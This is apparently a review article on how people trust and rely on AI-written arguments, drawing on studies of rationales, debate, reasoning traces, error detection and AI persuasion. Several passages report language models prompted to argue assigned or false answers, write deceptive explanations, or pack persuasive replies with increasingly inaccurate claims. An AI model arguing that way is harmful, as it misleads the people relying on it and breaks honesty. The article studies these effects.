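# Trust in AI-Generated Arguments in Human Deliberation

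## What does it mean to trust an AI argument?

An AI argument is a set of reasons for a conclusion, written by an AI system and read by people before they decide something. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce such arguments on almost any subject in seconds. Research on how people respond to these arguments draws on older work on autopilots and other automation, the psychology of taking advice, and recent experiments with language models.

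A hospital panel might have to decide whether a patient with advanced cancer should get an expensive new drug. The panel has the patient's file, its members' experience, and a two-page AI-written argument for the drug. That text could have come about in several ways.

The system may have recommended the drug and then explained its recommendation. This kind of explanation is a rationale. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) distinguishes the raw text a model generates before answering, a summary of that text, and a justification that a model writes afterwards. In the study, one model answered the question and a different model wrote the justification.

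Or someone may have told the system which side to take. A drug company could ask for the strongest case for its product and get one, whatever the evidence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) assigned a language model an answer to a reasoning question, told it to persuade the participant, and allowed it to state falsehoods. Researchers call an experimental condition consultancy when one AI argues for an assigned answer that is often wrong. The panel might instead receive opposing cases from two systems (an AI debate), or one text with arguments on both sides. An AI could also join the panel's discussion, either to make its own points or as an AI facilitator, which summarises, prompts quiet members and raises objections.

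The same paragraph about survival rates could appear in any of these, and a reader should treat it differently each time. In a rationale, the fact that the system favours the drug is itself some evidence, if the system has a good record. In advocacy it is no evidence, because the system would have produced an equally fluent case for refusal, so the reader can weigh only the content.

### Trust, reliance and warrant

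*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, such as the panel approving the drug because the AI recommended it. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. A doctor with four minutes per file may follow a system she distrusts, and a colleague who trusts the system may be too busy to use it.

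Jones and colleagues measured both how much people said they would rely on an assistant and how often they adopted its answers. One group of participants talked to an assistant that argued for the wrong answer on four questions in a row, and the researchers revealed the correct answer after each one. At the end, participants rated their likelihood of following this assistant's advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. Yet they had adopted its answer to the fifth question 61% of the time, compared with about 40% expected from chance switching. The researchers had picked a fifth question that each participant felt unsure about, which probably explains much of the gap. In a later experiment, where participants had answered the final question correctly and confidently, they switched to the assistant's answer 21% of the time. Still, a low rating clearly did not mean that people ignored the advice.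 High ratings can also mislead. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people may express strong trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. In principle, one can test this by making the system worse at its job and seeing whether trust falls. If the panel would have been just as impressed by a system that picked drugs at random but wrote well, its trust is unwarranted, even when the drug happens to be the right one. Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2024) found a clear case of unwarranted trust in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, where longer explanations raised people's confidence in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers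 more accurate.

### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's conclusion when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting its conclusion when it is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right conclusions and rejecting the wrong ones. Both failures predate language models. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

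Studies define over-reliance differently, so two experiments can report different rates of it for identical behaviour. Suppose a panel member favours the wrong treatment before she reads anything, the AI recommends the same treatment, and she sticks with it. She has over-relied on the AI under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, but not under a newer view that counts only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at the start, because here the AI changed nothing. Of the 22 studies in their review, ten take the traditional view, ten take the newer one, and two use a third scheme based on whether the technology's influence did good or harm.

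Automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's output is correct and to neglect evidence against it, is one possible cause of over-reliance. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) separates errors of commission, where people act on a wrong recommendation without checking it, from errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system gave no alert. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias, the only psychological bias the Act names.

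But people can over-rely on AI without this bias. A panel can read the AI's argument sceptically, look up two of its references and still accept a wrong conclusion because the false argument was well made. Such a panel needs a better way to check arguments, because a reminder to be vigilant would not prevent the mistake.

### One hundred cases

In a hypothetical year, the panel considers 100 AI recommendations, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. The table compares how the panel responds when it sees only the recommendation and when it also sees a persuasive rationale.

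| | Recommendation only: accepts | Recommendation only: rejects | With rationale: accepts | With rationale: rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (70) | 42 | 28 | 56 | 14 |
| AI wrong (30) | 6 | 24 | 12 | 18 |

The panel decides correctly when it accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one. Three figures follow.

- Accuracy rises from (42 + 24)/100 = 66% to (56 + 18)/100 = 74%.
- The share of wrong answers that the panel accepts doubles, from 6/30 = 20% to 12/30 = 40%.
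- The share of accepted answers that are wrong, which Palod and colleagues call "false trust", goes from 6/48 = 12.5% to 12/68 = 17.6%.

The rationale made the panel more accurate but also twice as likely to accept a mistake, because it made the panel more willing to accept any recommendation, right or wrong. Since right recommendations outnumbered wrong ones, the panel gained 14 good decisions and lost 6. With an AI that was right in only 30 cases, the same increase in willingness would have cut accuracy from 74% to 66%. Accuracy also counts all errors equally. If approving a wrong treatment does more than about 2.3 times (14/6) the harm of refusing a right one, the panel was better off without the rationale.

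The panel's discrimination, meaning how well it separates right conclusions from wrong ones regardless of how readily it accepts conclusions in general, has not changed. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, measures discrimination separately from the threshold for accepting. Let H be the share of right answers accepted and F the share of wrong answers accepted, and let Z convert a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Discrimination is d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), and the threshold is c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)], where lower values mean readier acceptance. In both halves of the table d′ is about 1.1, while c falls from +0.29 to −0.29. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models the choice of threshold and concludes that a neutral one works best when the human and the AI are about equally accurate, while readier acceptance helps if the AI is more accurate and can hurt if the human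 is.

Real data show similar patterns. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, a one-sided rationale raised accuracy from 53.8% to 58.3%. Acceptance of wrong answers also went from 54.2% to 58.0%, but with about 25 people per condition, that difference comes to only a few judgements. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of words contained a given theme. Those who saw an AI recommendation said yes on less evidence than those who worked without AI, but the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. The researchers would have missed this effect if they had compared only accuracy.

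Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that accepting an AI's wrong answer is not always over-reliance. If the available information makes the AI 90% likely to be right, accepting its answer is the best choice, even though the answer will be wrong one time in ten. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of siding with the AI when its answer differs from the person's own, and compare it with the level of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. A person over-relies only if their level is higher than the ideal.

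Their framework also divides the lost score into two parts. Let R be the ideal decision-maker's expected score, Rᵐ the best score possible at the person's actual reliance level, and B the person's actual score. Then R − Rᵐ is the loss from relying too much or too little overall, and Rᵐ − B is the loss from poor discrimination. (They scale both by the most that combining human and AI could add.) The objection is sound if the aim is to decide whether a reviewer, the person who weighs the argument, behaved sensibly. It matters less for a hospital choosing a procedure, because patients who get the wrong drug are harmed either way, so the count of accepted mistakes is still useful.

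Reviewers can also state how confident they are. A reviewer is well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so about 80% of the judgments they make with 80% confidence turn out to be correct. Discrimination is the separate ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. If 70 of the 100 recommendations are right, a panel member who gives each one a 70% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but shows no discrimination. The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower scores are better. For a recommendation given a 90% chance of being right, the squared gap is 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

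### Why experiments use questions with known answers

To fill in the table, someone has to know which recommendations were right, and hospitals often do not. A patient who takes the drug and dies might have died sooner without it. Jones and colleagues note more generally that feedback on advice often comes late, outcomes have many causes, and some historical, personal or political questions are never resolved. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that automation bias will also be hard to prove legally in many oversight decisions, because nobody can identify what the unbiased outcome would have been.

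Experimenters therefore use exam problems, puzzles and factual questions. Palod and colleagues used problems from the entrance examination for India's elite engineering colleges and recruited high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problem themselves. People who can work out the answer do not need the explanation, so their decisions are weak evidence of its effect. The researchers also made half of the AI's answers wrong, because with a nearly perfect AI, participants who accept every answer would do as well as those who think through each one.

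This control makes the experiments less realistic. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay participants, and few AI systems in real use are wrong half the time. The AI's accuracy affects some measures more than others. If the panel's AI were right in 95 cases out of 100 and the panel read rationales as before, only 2 of the 78 recommendations it accepted would be wrong, or 2.6%, though it would still accept 40% of the AI's mistakes. The 40% seems the safer figure to apply from a laboratory to a hospital, but even that may be too low. Romeo and Conti note that users can come to trust a more accurate system so much that they stop checking it.

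### Questions of value

Whether the drug extends life by three months on average is a factual question, even if nobody knows the answer. Whether three months with severe side effects are worth having, or worth money that could pay for nurses, is a question of value. Two well-informed people can disagree about it without either making a demonstrable error. Some philosophers think such questions have correct answers, but experimenters don't have those answers to check people's judgments against. Most of the panel's decisions involve both kinds of question, and an AI can move from "prolongs survival" to "should be approved" without pointing out that the second claim also depends on a value judgment.

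On value questions, even "accepting the AI's argument" is ambiguous, because it can mean agreeing with the conclusion or with the reasons for it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them AI advice on eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser recommended the option that a participant's values favoured but for reasons the participant ranked lower, another appealed to the participant's preferred values but recommended the opposite option, and a third matched on both. Participants most often wanted to consult the adviser that shared their reasons but reached the opposite decision (40% of choices). This result shows which advisers people prefer, not how well they judge, and the researchers inferred each participant's favoured option from a questionnaire instead of asking for it. But the study does establish that people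 can agree with a conclusion and not the reasons for it, or the reverse, and this difference is lost when a study records only the final choice.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, propose checking whether people achieved their goals and kept their well-being, if necessary weeks later. This helps with career or relationship advice. It works less well where the AI's argument may have changed the goals themselves, since someone who has adopted the AI's priorities may be content with the result.

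The alternative is to assess how people reached the decision. The easiest standard to test is whether they were informed, which means checking that panel members can correctly state the drug's benefits, risks and cost after reading the AI's case. One can also count the reasons they considered and check whether they can give the best case against their own choice. Panel members are consistent if they treat similar patients alike and don't reverse a decision because the AI presented the same facts in a different order. A fair process gives the patient and every panel member a real chance to be heard, and lets those affected see the reasons and contest them.

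None of these makes a decision right, and they can conflict. A one-sided case may leave the panel better informed about the drug but with fewer objections in mind. If every hospital in a country read the same AI argument, their decisions would probably become more consistent, but any bad reasoning in it would reach all of their patients.

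## Can people tell a sound AI argument from an unsound one?

Logicians call an argument sound when its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. People who have to act on an AI argument usually care more about whether its conclusion is right, which it can be even when the argument is unsound. For example, a hospital panel might correctly approve a drug after reading an AI-written argument that misdescribes the main trial. Most experiments test whether people can tell right conclusions from wrong ones, because conclusions are easy to score. A few test whether people notice faults in the reasoning.

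The usual point of comparison is *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a study from before chatbots were common. It gave online workers an AI's help on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Some people saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, while others also saw an explanation. Around 100 people worked in each condition. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the LSAT questions, the researchers found no software that could write a reasonable explanation, so they condensed explanations from a test-preparation book. Because the book explained only the correct options, they wrote a supporting argument for each of the wrong ones in the same style.

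Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks compared with showing only the AI's answer and confidence. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, an explanation of the AI's chosen answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's answers. When the researchers asked participants how they had used the AI's help, only 2% on the LSAT described doing this. The design made checking hard, since someone had written an equally confident argument for every option the AI might pick.

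### Hard science problems

Palod and colleagues ran a comparable test with text written by language models. The participants, in five groups of 25, mostly could not solve the exam problems themselves, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. Each person judged eight answers as correct or incorrect, earning $3 plus 25 cents for every accurate judgment. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four came at random from a larger pool.

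All the answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the full trace, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or reasons for and against the answer. The one-sided explanations looked like rationales but were advocacy, because the researchers had told a second model to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was.

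The share of wrong answers each group accepted can be calculated from its published recall and precision. Recall is the share of right answers that people accepted, and precision is the share of accepted answers that were right. Because right and wrong answers were equally common, the share of wrong answers accepted is recall × (1 − precision) / precision. For the group that saw only the answer, this is 0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533, or 53%. The table gives this share for every group, along with d′, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, and c, their threshold for accepting an answer. A lower c means they accepted answers more readily. Palod and colleagues also report the share of wrong answers accepted, and their figures differ from these by about a percentage point.

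| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Accepted answers that were wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% | 47% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Summary of trace | 65% | 52% | 56.2% | 45% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 58.3% | 44% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% | 42% | 0.57 | −0.42 |
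| Reasons for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% | 41% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group that saw only the answer, even though readers of one-sided explanations accepted more wrong answers. Given 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the answer-only group would accept about 61 right ones and 53 wrong ones, so its false trust would be about 47%. Readers of one-sided explanations would accept 75 right ones and 58 wrong ones. Their false trust would be lower, at 44%, because they would accept 14 more right answers and only five more wrong ones.

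If an AI is wrong half the time, a person who accepts every answer would have a false trust of 50%, and so would a person who decides by coin toss. The answer-only figure of 47% therefore mostly reflects how poorly people could tell which answers were right, as Palod and colleagues also explain in a footnote. False trust helps someone decide how far to believe an answer that a colleague has already approved, but it is a poor guide to how many of the AI's mistakes people accept. Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but by their own definition both reduced it.

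They also call traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative", and conclude that only the reasons for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures don't support this. A text that merely persuaded would raise acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. One-sided explanations raised it by 14 points for right answers and 5 points for wrong ones, and d′ more than doubled. The full trace matched the reasons for and against on accuracy and scored slightly higher on d′. The reasons for and against differed in that people who read them were as cautious as people who saw only the answer, whereas the trace and the one-sided explanation made people more willing to accept answers. That caution is valuable when approving a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

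These results rest on very few judgments. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the 95% margin of error on a difference between two groups is roughly 14 percentage points. The five-point rise in accepted mistakes is well within that margin, as is the drop from 53% to 47% for the reasons for and against. For overall accuracy, with about 200 judgments per group, the margin is about 10 points and the largest difference is 6.6. The increases of 14 and 15 points in accepted right answers are about as large as their margin. All these margins are too narrow, because they treat the judgments as independent when each person made eight. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons. Their experiment is weak evidence that explanations of any kind help people who cannot solve the problem, and it is too small to rank the kinds of explanation.

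Participants also said the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer for 83% of one-sided explanations and only 56.5% of full traces, although a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards. (Whether a trace itself shows how a model reached its answer is a separate question, called faithfulness.) *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, meaning whether it seems coherent and understandable, from its utility, meaning whether it helps people reach their goal. In this experiment, plausible explanations were not always useful. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful.

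Some of that gap may reflect good judgment. The published figures imply that 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% of those with helpful traces. A confusing trace may have been a weak sign that the answer was wrong, though again the numbers are small.

### Law-school questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit from AI explanations in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 science and engineering students ten LSAT questions each, along with unaltered answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT-5. They chose six questions the model had got right and four it had got wrong. The students were paid for each correct answer. They were split into four groups of 20, and the first column below shows what each group saw alongside the AI's answer.

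| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Chose the correct answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| AI's probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Students who read the AI's explanations made better use of its right answers and recovered from more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to do better than the AI alone, which scored 60%. To recover, a student had to reject the AI's answer and then find the correct one among the three other options, so a recovery rate of 47.5% doesn't mean that students followed the AI the rest of the time.

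The effect was larger than in the experiment on science problems, although the groups were no larger. Recovery rose from 22 out of 80 chances to 38 out of 80, and the advantage in accuracy over each of the other groups was statistically significant. However, Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which is probably a copying error, so the formal test for recovery deserves less weight than the raw counts.

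Explanations may have helped so much more here because of the type of question. Everything a reader needs for an LSAT question is in the passage and the options, so a patient reader can check an explanation against them. Most participants could not do this with the science problems. To that extent, the LSAT experiment measured what an explanation does for people who can follow the logic, while the science experiment measured what it does for people who have to trust most of it.

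Other work by Cohen and colleagues also suggests that the task matters. They gave 100 students puzzles that involved picking the shape that completes a visual pattern. Unaided students got 24.6% right, and groups who saw an AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%, but adding an explanation made no significant difference. Students with written AI explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those who saw its probabilities, a difference that fell just short of significance. In a smaller study, 27 students gave their own answer to each puzzle, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation, even though their accuracy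 did not improve. Words may be a bad medium for explaining a visual pattern.

But the type of question can't be the only reason, because the expert explanations had much less effect on the same LSAT questions with students from the same pool. Cohen and colleagues took those explanations from Bansal and colleagues, and each was a two-sentence argument for a single option. For the AI explanations, they asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on how each option related to the argument in the question, and they showed students the output unedited. When the AI picked B and the correct answer was D, students could apparently read its comments on both and compare them. For the visual puzzles, by contrast, the researchers asked a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to explain only the option it selected as best.

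This seems the most likely reason for the large effect, though Cohen and colleagues caution that they cannot isolate a cause because their studies differed in task, model and explanation. Students also rated the AI's comments clearer than the experts' short arguments, which could also explain the effect. Showing one group only the comment on the chosen option would help separate these possibilities.

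ChatGPT-5's probabilities did little to warn students of its mistakes, because it often gave a very high probability to its chosen option even when that option was wrong. Its written comments evidently gave students useful information that the probabilities did not. But even these students, who had comments on every option and were paid for accuracy, failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

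### Faults in the reasoning

Unlike the experiments above, *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) asked people to look for the faulty step in an AI's reasoning, using moral questions. Each of 800 online workers saw one case: a picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI's step-by-step reasoning to a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. They then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

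The researchers took reasoning they had checked for errors, then altered some of it in one of three ways. They removed an important step (an omission), reversed a claim so that the text contradicted itself, or added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. They also varied whether the verdict matched the label that human annotators had given the case. The table shows how many people reported an error.

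| | Undamaged reasoning | Omission | Contradiction | Invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict matched the label | 4% | 31% | 55% | 51% |
| Verdict did not match | 27% | 48% | 82% | 78% |
| All cases | 15.5% | 39.4% | 69.0% | 66.3% |

People caught about two-thirds of the contradictions and invented details but only 39% of the omissions. After accounting for the 15.5% who reported an error in undamaged reasoning, sensitivity (d′) was about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.75 for omissions. A careful reader can find a contradiction in the text, but noticing an omission requires thinking of what should have been there. For example, a hospital panel reading a case for a drug may have no way of knowing that the text leaves out an unfavourable trial.

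Omissions also seem to be the most common fault in practice. When Park, Deng and colleagues examined unaltered explanations from six models, omissions accounted for roughly 56–68% of the cases, depending on the model. But not every omission is a failure, since people often leave out obvious steps. Some participants may have noticed a gap and thought it too trivial to report, so the 39% could understate how many people saw it.

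The verdict had a large effect on the answers. People reported every kind of damage less often when the verdict matched the label, which was also when they were more likely to agree with it. Reports of errors in undamaged reasoning fell as well, from 27% to 4%, though some of the 27% may have been right, since reasoning that ends in a wrong verdict has presumably gone wrong somewhere. For contradictions, the gap between damaged and undamaged reasoning was 51 points when the verdict matched and 55 when it didn't. For omissions it was 27 and 21. So the verdict mainly changed how ready people were to report an error and had little effect on their ability to find one, but in practice a reader who likes the conclusion still lets more faults pass.

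Confident wording had a similar effect. The researchers rewrote the reasoning to sound confident ("definitely", "obvious"), hedged ("might", "perhaps") or neutral. Reports of errors fell from 50.4% with hedged wording to 47.0% with neutral and 40.5% with confident wording, while agreement and stated trust hardly changed. Park, Deng and colleagues take this to mean that confident language suppresses scrutiny. But the three percentages average 46%, well below the 58% average for damaged reasoning, so they apparently include the undamaged texts. Confident wording may therefore have reduced false reports of errors as well as correct ones.

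Participants who missed an error trusted the system about as much as those whose text contained none (3.12 and 3.23 out of 7), while those who reported an error rated their trust at 1.99. Since people respond to the faults they notice, it matters more that they notice so few omissions. In 27.5% of cases with an omission, the participant missed it and also gave the verdict or the system a rating of 5 or more. The rate was about half that for contradictions and invented details.

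### False explanations for news headlines

The LSAT students could look for weaknesses in the AI's logic, but even a logical argument can rest on invented facts. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of fault. In the experiment, 589 Americans rated statements such as news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only "this is true" or "this is false". Others also saw a reason from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which the researchers had prompted to complete the sentence "This is false because…" or "This is true because…" regardless of the facts.

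When an AI gave a wrong verdict on a headline without a reason, belief in false headlines rose by 0.71 points and belief in true ones fell by 1.72. Adding a false explanation moved belief further in the same directions, by 0.32 and 0.72 points, less than half the effect of the verdict alone. People deferred to the unexplained verdicts even though they had already rated the headlines themselves.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They had not planned this comparison, and part of the difference may come from the limits of the rating scale. If someone already rates a true headline at 4, their rating can rise by only one point after an honest explanation but can fall by three after a deceptive one. So if people's initial ratings were even slightly better than chance, they had less room to move after honest explanations.

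The researchers sorted the explanations by whether the AI's verdict would follow if the explanation were true. Suppose a false headline claims that a city has banned bicycles. "The council has outlawed all two-wheeled vehicles" is a logically valid explanation, because if it were true, the headline would be too. "The council wants quieter streets" is invalid, because the council could want that without banning bicycles. For false headlines, belief was 0.35 points lower after invalid explanations than after valid ones, roughly the amount that explanations had added on average. For true headlines that the AI called false, validity made no significant difference.

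People can therefore sometimes notice that a reason doesn't support its conclusion, even when they know nothing about the subject. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a summary of the same experiment, recommends teaching people logical thinking. That may be worth trying, but the experiment didn't test it, and training in logic would do little against the logically valid explanation about two-wheeled vehicles. Readers have to know or look up what the council did to reject that explanation.

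### Who does better, and on what

Knowing the subject seems to help more than any explanation. Palod and colleagues asked participants before each problem whether they could solve it. Those who said they knew the answer immediately judged the AI's answer correctly 80% of the time when they saw it without an explanation. Those who said they could not solve the problem were right 46.7% of the time with the answer alone, slightly worse than chance, 51.2% with a one-sided explanation, and between 57% and 59% with a trace, a summary or reasons for and against. Among people who said they knew the answer, accuracy was lower with a full trace (63.6%) or with reasons for and against (61.5%) than with no explanation, possibly because the extra text led some of them to abandon a correct judgment. But these figures come from about 1,000 judgments split into 15 groups, and the groups of people who said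 they knew the answer were probably among the smallest.

Self-rated knowledge is less reliable. In the headline experiment, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable were more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation. The two studies' results may differ because exam participants who claimed to know an answer had to give it before they saw the AI's, whereas nobody tested what the headline readers knew. Deceptive explanations can also supply details that help people feel well informed.

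Danry and colleagues gave participants three questions from the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people resist an intuitive but wrong first answer. Earlier research had linked high scores to being good at spotting false news. In this study, scores made no significant difference to how much a deceptive AI swayed people, whether or not it gave an explanation. People who trusted AI more were swayed more by its verdict alone, but adding a false explanation increased its influence about equally for trusting and distrusting people.

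Confident people resist AI advice more. In the three-stage puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, students whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest. This resistance helps only when the confidence is justified; otherwise it is under-reliance.

People are best at catching an AI's mistakes when they would not have made the same mistakes themselves. In the book-review task studied by Bansal and colleagues, most people working without the AI correctly judged most of the reviews it got wrong. Explaining the AI's choice in that task raised people's accuracy on its mistakes by about 5% compared with showing only its confidence. The same kind of explanation made people worse at catching mistakes on beer reviews and the LSAT, where the AI was also right on many items that people found hard, which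 gave them more reason to defer to it. One participant in the beer task described getting several reviews wrong and then "going with Marvin's recommendation every time" (Marvin was the researchers' name for the AI). A panel of cancer specialists might likewise catch an AI's mistakes about a drug they prescribe every week but defer to it about one they have never used.

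## What makes AI arguments persuasive, and does truth help?

Readers often miss what an argument leaves out and can seldom check its facts, so an argument may persuade them for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Kobi Hackenburg of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has led two large projects on those reasons.

In the first, 76,977 UK adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted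 opinion by 8.3 points. The table shows what raised the effect. The gains can't be added together because the comparisons used different models.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size as the old one | 3.5 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Selecting replies for persuasiveness (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
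| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a participant's opinion. At every turn, the AI drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching a much larger commercial one.

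Personal information helped surprisingly little, given how much people worry about tailored political messages. Some well-known techniques, including recasting the case in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction to persuade. The instruction to use facts and evidence did best, at 10.6 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

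That instruction led the models to make more factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions. Newer models may make even more claims. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot with the same persuasion prompt made about two factual claims per message, 2.9 times the rate in the 2025 experiments.

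The extra claims were less reliable. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

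This could mean that false claims persuade better than true ones. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests instead that a model that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of reliable ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. Telling a model to fabricate information did not significantly increase its persuasiveness either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

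### Against champion debaters

Hackenburg's second project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled people in four experiments. The 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations without knowing whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

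| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters received eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

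The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6), so under those limits the AI was about as persuasive as the best people in the experiment.

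### Is it the number of facts?

The test with the slowed-down AI shows that long, fast replies gave the AI its lead, but not which feature of those replies mattered. Short replies have less detail and less room to answer objections, and slow ones give the reader more time to think. Hackenburg and colleagues believe that the number of factual claims matters most. The limit cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. It also lowered participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100, nearly twice the drop in their ratings of how enjoyable or understanding it was. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion.

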